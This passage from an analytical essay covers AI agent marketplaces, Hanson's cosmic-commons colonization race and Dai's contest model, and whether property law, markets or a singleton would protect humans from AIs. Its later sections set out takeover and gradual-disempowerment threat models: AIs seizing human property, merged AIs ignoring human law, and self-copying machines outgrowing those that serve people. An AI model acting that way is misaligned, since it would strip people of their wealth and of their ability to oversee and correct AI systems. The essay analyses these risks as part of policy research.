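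*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks more directly at the resources needed to run a team, using agents that built web applications in teams of different sizes. Token use per agent fell until a team had about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Because the agents were all working on the same project, this is evidence against the idea that internal costs would disappear if no worker shirked. A better way of organizing the team could raise the number above eight, however, and token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

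### Marketplaces run by AI agents

Other experiments study AI agents as traders with separate gains and losses. This is closer to a market order, although the experimenter still sets each agent's goals and property. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a market for producing news reports, in which agents with access to different data bid for steps of the work. Both the agents and the platform made a profit in simulation.

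*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labor market in which AI workers bid for jobs, build reputations and can spend time on training. Most of the models did better than simple fixed strategies. The two leaders, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, each took only about 15 percent of the market. GPT-OSS-120B won 93 percent of its bids by asking for low prices, while GPT-5 asked for more and won only 59 percent but earned almost as much. This is weak evidence that AI labor markets would stay competitive, because a leader in the real economy could use its profits to buy its rivals.

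The most basic test is whether AI traders find the right trades. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic economic experiments with AI agents in place of people. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when their offers meet. The AI markets approached the equilibrium price more slowly than human markets or never reached it, and they captured less of the possible gains from trade.

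Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can make one for $2, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $11, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. If the $4 buyer instead buys from the $2 seller, and the $10 buyer from the $5 seller, the total gain is only $7, so $4 of value is lost.

Struski and colleagues also found large differences between model families and between buyers and sellers, so the cost of using a market may depend on which models a firm and its trading partners use. If AI agents remain worse traders than people, firms will have a reason to do more work in-house, even if searching for a supplier costs almost nothing. Training agents to trade well would weaken that reason.

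## Whether competition would burn the cosmic commons

In all of these markets, every item had an owner before trading began, but nearly everything beyond the solar system is unowned. These unclaimed resources are the cosmic commons. If whoever reaches a star first can keep it, rival colonists may spend most of their resources on getting there first. Bostrom lists such a race among the problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Hanson (1998) modeled the race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

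### The fastest colonists

Hanson's colonists travel as seeds, packages of equipment that can turn a star's raw materials into a working economy. A seed lands at an unclaimed star and grows into a colony, which after some years launches its own seeds toward more distant stars. Many fail or hit something on the way. The first seed to land at a star owns it.

The model makes four main assumptions. Colonists have varied values, or their values change over generations. Each colony is independent enough to act on its own values. Nobody can enforce ownership of a star that no one has reached. And the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to leave the others behind. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nothing travels faster than light.

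A colony has to decide how long to grow, how many seeds to launch and how far to send them. In an illustrative example (the figures are not Hanson's), seeds fly at half the speed of light, and nine out of ten fail for every 10 light-years traveled. A colony's growth slows as it uses up the best resources, so it can launch 10 seeds after 20 years, 100 after 30 years or 1,000 after 100 years.

| Seeds launched | Years at the star | Distance flown | Seeds that survive | Average speed of advance |
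|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 light-years | 1 | 25% of light speed |
| 100 | 30 | 10 light-years | 10 | 20% of light speed |
| 100 | 30 | 20 light-years | 1 | 29% of light speed |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 light-years | 1 | 19% of light speed |

Colonists who send 100 seeds 10 light-years multiply tenfold in each generation. But colonists who send the same 100 seeds twice as far soon overtake them. Any group at the front that has survivors to spare can trade them for speed in this way, until it has none to spare. Let *x* be the distance flown, *T* the time from one landing to the next, *N* the number of seeds launched, and *A* the number a colony must launch for one to survive. The colonists at the leading edge are those who

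maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *N*/*A* at 1 or more.

They therefore move at the fastest speed they can sustain, and each colony leaves on average one surviving successor.

Colonies at the front therefore spend nearly all their resources on launching seeds. Suppose a colony using the fastest strategy in the table spends a tenth of its resources on art, and so launches 90 seeds instead of 100. It would leave 0.9 successors on average. If every generation did the same, the lineage would shrink to about half a percent of its original size after 50 generations.

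If the risk of failure per light-year is constant, colonists in the model do not launch until growth at their star begins to slow. Hanson infers that nobody will leave the solar system in earnest while economic growth here is still speeding up. Colonists would also give up many plain seeds for a sturdier one. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a voyage, one in a million survives when seeds are twice as penetrating, so each of these is worth a million plain ones.

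### What the race leaves behind

Most colonized space would eventually lie far behind the front. Some colonists fall behind through bad luck, and Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' values and try to catch up. Because the best stars are already taken, they settle for worse ones, stay longer at each, and launch more but slower seeds. On average, each generation still falls further back. They ignore any resource that would take too long to exploit, and Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

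The comparison is less bleak than the paper's title suggests, because the first wave of colonists could leave behind most of the galaxy's starlight and much of its mass. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much of both unused and no sign of aliens. He suggested that a wave of colonists might have passed through long ago. He doesn't estimate what share of resources the race would destroy. He also accepts that slower colonists with different values could follow the first wave and use what it left. If they moved at 79 percent of its speed, they would reach about half the volume it reached, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49.

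Hanson's 2008 restatement of the model, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, is even less bleak. A colony that has already launched its seeds can leave a few colonists behind with almost no effect on the race. They could develop the star and then resettle the deserted ones around it, which would turn the region from "dead and empty to lively and full". Later arrivals could not easily remove them, because Hanson expects conquering a developed star to take more resources than it yields. Competition would select only weakly against leaving such colonists behind. The eventual use of most of space would then depend on the values of whoever happened to stay.

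### A contest for one galaxy

Hanson's model predicts who wins the race, but not how much they waste. Dai has proposed a simple contest that gives a number. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they burn amounts *a* and *b* of what they own, A gets a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the new galaxy and ends up with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Burning a little more raises A's winnings at the rate *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A stops when this rate falls to 1, where the extra winnings only match the extra amount burned. B reasons in the same way, so both burn the same amount, 0.25 of a galaxy, which is half of what each owned. They split the new galaxy evenly, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed on an even split from the start, each would have finished with a whole one.

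The contest extends easily beyond Dai's two players. If *n* players own equal parts of the first galaxy, together they burn (*n* − 1)/*n* of it, which is 90 percent for ten players. The loss also depends on how much extra effort helps. If each player's share is proportional to its spending raised to the power *r*, the total burned is

*r*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| *r* | Odds for a player who spends twice as much as a rival | Burned by two players | Burned by ten players |
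|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| **0.5** | 1.41 to 1 | 25% | 45% |
| **0.1** | 1.07 to 1 | 5% | 9% |
| **0.01** | 1.007 to 1 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Much of the disagreement about the cosmic commons comes down to the value of *r*.

### What speed costs

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in effect puts *r* close to zero. He thinks colonists could use a tiny share of their resources to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would gain them almost nothing. He says he has not looked into this seriously and could be wrong.

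Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates how fast probes could travel, assuming that colonists can convert matter completely into energy. If they turn a fraction *f* of their mass into probes and burn the rest to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. The table uses this formula for a voyage of 100,000 light-years, about the width of the galaxy, and leaves out the fuel needed to stop.

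| Matter burned per kilogram of probe | Speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 86.6% of light speed | 115,470 years |
| 9 kg | 99.5% of light speed | 100,504 years |
| 99 kg | 99.995% of light speed | 100,005 years |

Going from 9 kilograms to 99 saves about 500 years, and adding any more saves at most another five. High speeds also require few resources compared with what the probes can reach. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tons of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96 percent of light speed.

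But the race could still consume vast resources despite diminishing returns to fuel. When the first to arrive takes everything, a lead of five years is worth as much as a lead of 5,000. Sandberg finds that if two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send identical probes to the same stars slightly faster and claim them all. Each side would then have a reason to keep committing more resources than the other, even if they added little speed.

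Rivals would stop burning more fuel to go faster once their probes reached the highest speed at which they could travel safely. At very high speeds, a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb, and interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that this gas would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed. Thinner or better-shielded probes could go faster, but they would have a limit too. If flying at the limit uses up a billionth of a galaxy for each of two rivals, a race over speed alone uses up two billionths. Greenblatt is therefore probably right about speed, provided the limit is low enough that reaching it uses up little.

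### More ships, war and repeated stages

Sides already flying at the limit can still launch more probes. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets and accepts that they could use up any amount of resources. If a group's chance of landing first equals its share of all the probes sent, *r* is 1 and Dai's contest applies exactly. If both sides have already sent so many that distance and luck decide the result, *r* is much smaller.

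Dai makes a similar reply. He grants that chasing the last fraction of light speed gains nothing meaningful, but he expects colonists to build more colony ships, and warships to escort them. War could even push *r* above 1. If a fleet twice as large won at odds of four to one, *r* would be 2, and two players would burn the entire first galaxy. This would be less likely if Hanson is right that settled stars are easy to defend, because colonists would then fight only over undeveloped stars.

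Dai also thinks the contest would happen many times. Galaxies far beyond the frontier may be too distant for anyone to settle directly, so each galaxy won would become a base for the next race. Repetition alone does not raise the share lost, because if each contest burns half of the prize, half is burned in total. But a galaxy that gives access to others is worth more than its own stars. If A and B therefore valued the second galaxy at twice its size, each would burn 0.5, which is everything it owned.

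Stopping on the way can be the faster strategy. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years to fly there directly, but if it first spends roughly a decade taking over nearby stars, it can use their energy to arrive after 214 years.

The number of stages also determines how long selection can act. Hanson assumes that seeds must stop often because long voyages fail too frequently. If each voyage covers 20 light-years, crossing the galaxy takes 5,000 generations. Other participants in the debate with Dai think probes could reach every star in the galaxy in one or two voyages. A lineage that spends a tenth of its resources on art would keep 81 percent of its size after two generations, so selection within one galaxy would hardly matter. Selection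 would have more time to act during the spread between galaxies.

The length of the race also limits how much colonists can burn before it ends. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, while a race across the galaxy at nearly light speed takes about 100,000. Using all the starlight emitted during the race would consume about a hundred-thousandth of the light the stars will ever produce. Dai answers that colonists might use up a star much sooner by turning its matter directly into energy, for instance with small black holes. Nobody knows whether this is practical on such a scale. Forethought calls the likely waste "pretty unclear" because it depends on how quickly colonists could harvest most of a star's energy.

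After looking into it, one participant who had believed Hanson's conclusion lowered his confidence that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy to about 30 percent. That estimate seems reasonable. The physics makes it unlikely that speed alone would consume much, but we can infer little from it about fleets, and no one has estimated *r* for a real conflict over stars.

Colonists may lose more by using resources too early than by burning fuel in the race. Computers need less energy per calculation when their surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. A colony with a secure claim to its star could wait, but one that expected an attack might use everything at once. Nearly all the potential value would then be lost, even if the race to get there had used almost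 no resources.

### Whether patient colonists could keep up

The race could also eliminate everyone who cares about anything except expansion, though Shulman argued in 2012 that this is unlikely. He imagined two neighboring civilizations, the Locusts, who want only to expand, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand just as aggressively as the Locusts, then start creating happy lives once nothing is left to claim.

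The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry their long-term goals, but any probe must already store a huge amount of engineering and navigation information. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter far less than ordinary variation in the distance between stars.

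Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest several billion light-years out of reach, so the race must end. Shulman also expects error-correcting codes to prevent most accidental changes in the probes' goals. Deliberate changes would be harder to rule out, as Bostrom argued about digital minds in general.

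Hanson agreed that patient colonists could gain a large share of the resources if they controlled a large share of the frontier at the start and waited to enjoy each star until it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman's proposal amounts to building both into the probes before launch.

Shulman's argument explains how good values could survive better than it explains how resources could. While the race lasts, the Eudaimonians burn as many resources as the Locusts. Shulman expects them to cut back as unclaimed galaxies run out, because extra speed then gains them less. Two Eudaimonian civilizations that cared impartially about happy lives would have no reason to race each other, since each would be content for the other to settle the galaxy.

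### Owning stars before anyone reaches them

Hanson's result depends on nobody being able to own a star before reaching it. If A and B each receive half of the second galaxy before anyone leaves, neither has a reason to race. They can travel using as few resources as they like and sell the stars they do not want. The model is therefore an argument for property rights in stars, and it counts against a market order only if such rights would require a singleton.

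Dai suggested this solution on a mailing list as early as March 1998, proposing that colonists divide up the stars before leaving home and that nearby colonists enforce the division. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that anyone could catch the "sooners", a term for settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the 1889 land rush officially began. In his model, the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with their lead, and by the time a pursuer arrives they have launched more seeds.

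Dai also suggested that colonists could attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson replied that the colonists would have to treat every probe that could not prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that those who stayed ahead might not care. Relatives who settled a large region might keep order within it, but they would still fear falling behind their neighbors. He admitted that he had not modeled a world with enforceable rights.

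In a later exchange with Hanson, Dai compared space to the public land that the American Homestead Acts gave to settlers. Hanson answered that early settlers on Earth also build things that help later ones, so economists find it hard to tell whether people arrived too early or too late. He agreed that colonists would move too fast in his model of space, which has little innovation or shared infrastructure. But he thought property rights there would be very hard to enforce, because enforcers would arrive too late to matter.

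Suppose that in Dai's contest A and B agree to split the second galaxy, but B secretly spends 0.01 of a galaxy to get there first and takes it all. B ends up with 1.49 galaxies instead of 1, and A with 0.5. Even if A then confiscates everything B left at home, B still has the whole second galaxy and is no worse off than if it had kept its word. If the prize were a hundred galaxies, confiscation would hardly deter anyone. A and B would have to prevent launches that broke the agreement.

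Colonists could agree on ground rules while they are still close together. Hanson's 2008 chapter explains why they would have some time. As long as the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, later ships will be richer and more advanced than any that left early, and can overtake them. Central threats and rewards stop being effective only once that growth slows and enough independent colonists have a lead. Sandberg also warns that colonists must agree on rules before they lose contact, although he doubts that settlement would otherwise waste much.

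Rivals might enforce rules against racing by inspecting each other's launch sites, without a common ruler. After departure, enforcement would have to travel with the colonists. Forethought's nightwatchmen, AIs that would travel on every probe, could also block launches that broke the rules. Together the nightwatchmen would probably amount to a singleton, but trade could still allocate everything the rules left open.

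The AI Futures Project recommends a related plan in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical LessWrong post, the scenario ends with permanent property rights over cosmic resources, and some people buy up others' galaxies. In that ending, people trade parts of the commons that colonists might otherwise have raced to claim.

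Neither an agreement made on Earth nor a singleton formed here would bind aliens, though. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson estimates that our descendants would meet other expanding civilizations in roughly a billion years. A singleton that expected this would have the same reason as any independent colony to expand quickly at its outer border. Sandberg calculates that it should aim mainly for stars near the distance where the two expansions would meet, since most of the resources it could still claim are there.

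A world government might instead ban interstellar colonies altogether, as Hanson has come to expect. He thinks the conflict between such a government and would-be colonists may become the main political divide of the future. A ban would prevent the waste of the race in Dai's contest, but it would leave the players with less. Ten players who burn 90 percent of one galaxy to win another end up with 1.1 galaxies between them, more than the single galaxy they would keep under a ban.

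## What each order would mean for humans

A person who owned a galaxy would still depend on others to respect her claim, and they might be AIs far more capable than she was. Once AIs do all the work, people cannot earn wages or go on strike. They would keep their wealth only if whoever held power respected their property or cared about them, and their influence over decisions only if those in power still had some reason to listen.

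### Whether property law would protect people

Hanson thinks good law would protect people better than good values in AIs would. In his 2009 post *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares a future run by robots vastly more capable than people to a country where one might retire. A retiree has no skills to sell and cares little what the locals believe. She wants low prices and safety from theft.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that interest rates have long been high enough for small savings today to support many descendants, if property rights stay secure. War and theft remain a danger to those savings.

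The argument holds only if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans. Robots whose contracts depend on the courts that protect a pensioner's shares have a reason to keep those courts honest. Hanson admits that newcomers with votes might overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

Dai replied in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves, let alone the law that protects humans. Trying to protect humans by preserving today's institutions would then be futile.

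Hanson's argument holds only if there are many AIs with conflicting goals and they have no easier way than law to settle disputes. Dai's argument holds only if merging is easy and includes nearly every powerful AI. If only half of them merged, the merged AI would still have to deal with the other half, and law might be the easiest way to do so. If merging left three or four AIs, they could probably manage with a private treaty that ignored humans.

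Merging would remove the need for law but wouldn't change the AIs' goals. If the drug AI works loyally for a hospital group and merges with the shipping AI, part of the joint AI's goal is still to serve the hospital group, whose owners could keep their wealth without courts. Dai's reply is therefore strongest against people who, like Hanson, rely on law instead of the AIs' goals.

### Whether AIs could keep the law for themselves

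AIs that stayed separate might still exclude humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not become known as a thief. They similarly expect AIs to respect each other's property but not ours, especially if the AIs can inspect each other's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The human residents would predictably stop obeying the mice, though nobody can predict when.

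Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would hesitate to seize human property because each would fear being next. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, and would win any war over it. In his view, they refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterward. After the Bolsheviks seized Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by about 80 percent, though a civil war was also partly to blame.

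In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan asked why AIs would not rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, answered that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that runs a laboratory now may later have to live on its savings, so it has a reason to protect idle owners. Filan thought AIs might be much easier to upgrade than humans. An AI that expected to stay useful forever would have less reason to protect idle owners.

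A simple calculation, which is not Assadi's, shows how much fear would be enough. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and the AIs could divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). If the theft also added *p* to each AI's chance of later losing everything, its expected wealth would be multiplied by

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*),

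so the theft pays only if *p* is less than *s*. If humans own 90 percent of everything, like the mice, AIs would accept almost any risk to take it. If humans own a thousandth, an added risk of 0.2 percent is enough to deter them. People may therefore be safer with a small part of a huge economy than with most of it.

The added risk could also be close to zero. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a commitment by a large majority to side with whoever is attacked. Two things then deter theft. Anyone who organizes one risks exposure before enough others have joined, and each theft makes the next one easier. Both deterrents weaken if society has one obvious dividing line, because everyone can then guess which side the others will take, and robbing the minority may look like a one-time exception. The essay therefore expresses hope for many kinds of AI and many mixtures of human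 and machine, all under the same laws.

American history suggests that a society can make such an exception. The Cherokees had treaties with the federal government and had taken up American methods of farming, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The government still expelled them later that decade. Assadi considers this a costly mistake because other tribes stopped trusting American offers. But the settlers' property remained secure, so robbing one group did not make everyone else afraid of being next. Assadi guesses that AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears suddenly, and less likely if varied AIs gradually join companies alongside people.

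Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose. In a related case, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that if AIs lack such rights, humans and AIs face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best to disempower the other. Their proposal assumes that AIs will want to hire people, while Assadi's is meant to work even if people live only off what they own.

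### A market that stops producing for people

Secure ownership is worth little if the economy stops making anything people want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a competitive economy where this happens even though humans own every firm and all the electricity.

Each firm in the model runs one machine and chooses how much electricity to give it. More electricity produces more output, with diminishing returns and an upper limit, and the total supply of electricity is fixed. The machine's software turns the first *h* units of output into new machines with the same software and any remainder into consumer goods. Machines wear out after one round of production. Firms take prices as given and can enter the market freely. Humans can unplug a machine but cannot change its software.

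Suppose each machine produces 3 units. If *h* is 1, it replaces itself and leaves 2 units for people, which is the efficient outcome. Suppose a copying error then creates a few machines with *h* = 1.1, which leave 1.9 units each. If they receive the same electricity as the others, the faulty line grows to 117 times its original size in 50 generations, while the efficient line stays the same size. Ely and Szentes call a market equilibrium evolutionarily stable if no small group of altered machines can outgrow the existing ones in this way. Whether a stable equilibrium leaves anything for people depends on what buyers can observe.

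| What a buyer knows about a machine | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| **Its exact software** | An efficient economy can be stable, given the right prices |
| **Nothing** | Machines produce only machines |
| **A slightly inaccurate count of how many machines its maker produced** | Machines produce only machines |

Buyers who know the software can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. A firm would lose money by running such a machine at full power, so it cuts the electricity and that line of machines dies out. Buyers who don't know the software treat all machines alike, and the faulty ones spread. In the only stable equilibrium, the price of electricity and of machines is zero, so humans have nothing to consume even though they own everything.

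The third result is the paper's main theorem, and it holds however accurate the count is, as long as it is not perfect. Let the error in the count lie between −*a* and *a*. A faulty machine is certain to be exposed only when its count is above 1 + *a*, the highest an efficient machine can get. Even if buyers then destroy all its offspring, the faulty line multiplies in each generation by at least

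*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no more than *x*. This equals 1 when *h* is 1. Raising *h* slightly adds copies at once but barely changes the chance of exposure, so the product rises above 1 and the faulty line spreads.

The proof requires large errors to become steadily rarer until they vanish at the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the frequency of errors falls linearly to zero there. A machine with *h* = 1.01 then has a 0.5 percent chance of exposure, and its line grows by about 0.5 percent per generation. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the chance of exposure would be 5 percent. The line would then shrink by about 4 percent per generation (1.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.96), and the proof would not work.

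The theorem is disturbing because nobody in the model steals, and no AI plans to harm anyone. But it shows only that prices alone might fail. At 0.5 percent per generation, a line that started as a millionth of all machines would take about 2,800 generations to match the rest, which might give people time to notice that stores were emptying. Buyers could also check that a new machine's code exactly matched an approved version, even if no one understood it. This would stop copying errors, but not harmful changes from deliberate retraining.

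*The Selfish Machine* objects to evolutionary arguments of this kind in general. It argues that even ruthless competition need not favor selfish machines, because intelligent people choose which AIs to keep and can select for obedience. This is a good answer when buyers can see the trait they are selecting for, but in Ely and Szentes's model, the faulty machines spread because buyers cannot see that trait well enough.

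### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry from markets to culture and the state. Companies pay people because they need workers, states need their citizens, and cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive. AI could weaken all three pressures, and each loss could speed up the others. For example, companies run by AIs could lobby for laws that favor them, while media made by AIs persuaded voters to accept those laws. Humans could lose influence this way without anyone planning a takeover. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robots become the main consumers, and stock prices come to depend on industries in which robots serve robots.

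*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people will lose their wages, but the income has to go to someone. If AIs own nothing, it all goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs earn wages, rapid copying may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever is left. People with money would also still decide which films and news services made a profit. If developers had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders of the main states and AI companies that they were losing control. There are only dozens of these leaders, so they could probably coordinate to stop it. The paper considers it about ten times less likely that well-aligned AIs would leave every human powerless than that a few people would take nearly all power or misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe.

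This is a better answer for people who own a lot of capital than for everyone else. It is also weaker under Assadi's proposal, because AIs with property rights could accumulate capital of their own. People would then be like the lineage that spent part of its income on leisure. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all capital, which earns 20 percent a year. If the AIs reinvest everything and people spend a tenth of their returns, people own only 30 percent of the total after 50 years. They are far richer than when they started, but they have lost much of their influence wherever influence depends on wealth.

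Defenders of the original argument add that ownership depends on a state to enforce it. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, but a pensioner cannot. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. Critics answer that English kings lost their power in open conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled after an invasion in 1688.

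In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) likewise doubts that people would gradually become powerless without resisting. He objects that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He expects fear of AI to cause upheaval before AI itself does, much as a rumor can ruin a sound bank. Resistance does seem likely, but a general strike works only while employers need workers, so people would have to win lasting guarantees before automation was complete.

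Voting might give people leverage for longer than striking does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects people to keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests directing aid to those who lose their jobs. But this assumes that governments will still obey voters, which *Gradual Disempowerment* disputes.

### One irreversible mistake or a slow loss

A singleton that shared human aims would make most of these protections unnecessary. It could look after people who owned nothing, and it could stop self-copying machines without relying on prices. People might even keep much of their say, because the singleton could enforce a few rules and leave them to govern themselves. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AIs will gain power is not enough to show that humans will lose it. But people's aims conflict, and a system loyal to one ruler would leave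 everyone else dependent on that ruler's goodwill.

Under a singleton with other aims, people would have no rival system to turn to. Assadi accepts that his argument would not protect them, because a lone AI has no partners whose trust it could lose by robbing humans. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software, which could produce such an AI, at only 5 to 10 percent, because he thought the need for chips and outside data would hold it back. He also expected AIs to work alongside people for a long time because AI skills were so uneven. The best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book flights. AI has improved a great deal since then, so this period may be shorter than he expected.

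According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A mistake in a singleton's goals could cause both on the singleton's first day. In a market order, people might lose influence in many small steps and still be able to reverse some of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that creating a singleton carries a 20 percent chance of a permanent mistake and no risk afterward, while a market order carries a 0.5 percent chance of permanent loss every year. The market order's cumulative risk is lower for the first 44 years and higher after that. If people could catch and reverse nine out of ten losses that would otherwise be permanent, it would stay lower for about 446 years. If the yearly risk fell fast enough, the total might never reach 20 percent.

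Someone who prefers a singleton can argue that its main risk comes at one moment that its designers can prepare for, and that success would end the pressure of competition. In a market order, each new generation of AIs could break the law or drift away from serving people. Hanson, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, thinks the singleton's advantage is an illusion. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested aiming for AIs that are provably benign and will only ever build benign successors. Hanson answered that this would take strict control over all later generations. He thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, and that many such contracts have succeeded in the past.

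Those examples come from societies in which old and young were the same kind of being and the young expected to grow old themselves, so the examples are weaker evidence about AIs that will never need a human's help. The case for a singleton has a different weakness. The singleton's designers would have to get its goals right the first time, and a flaw might stay hidden until the system was too powerful to correct.

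*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slow problems are less urgent, because people can study them as they appear and use AI to help solve them, whereas by the time a takeover is visible, it may be too late to respond. But having time to respond helps only if someone can act for everyone. In Ely and Szentes's model, humans could unplug any machine, but individual firms could not tell which were faulty. A government could have shut them all down and started again from an approved copy.
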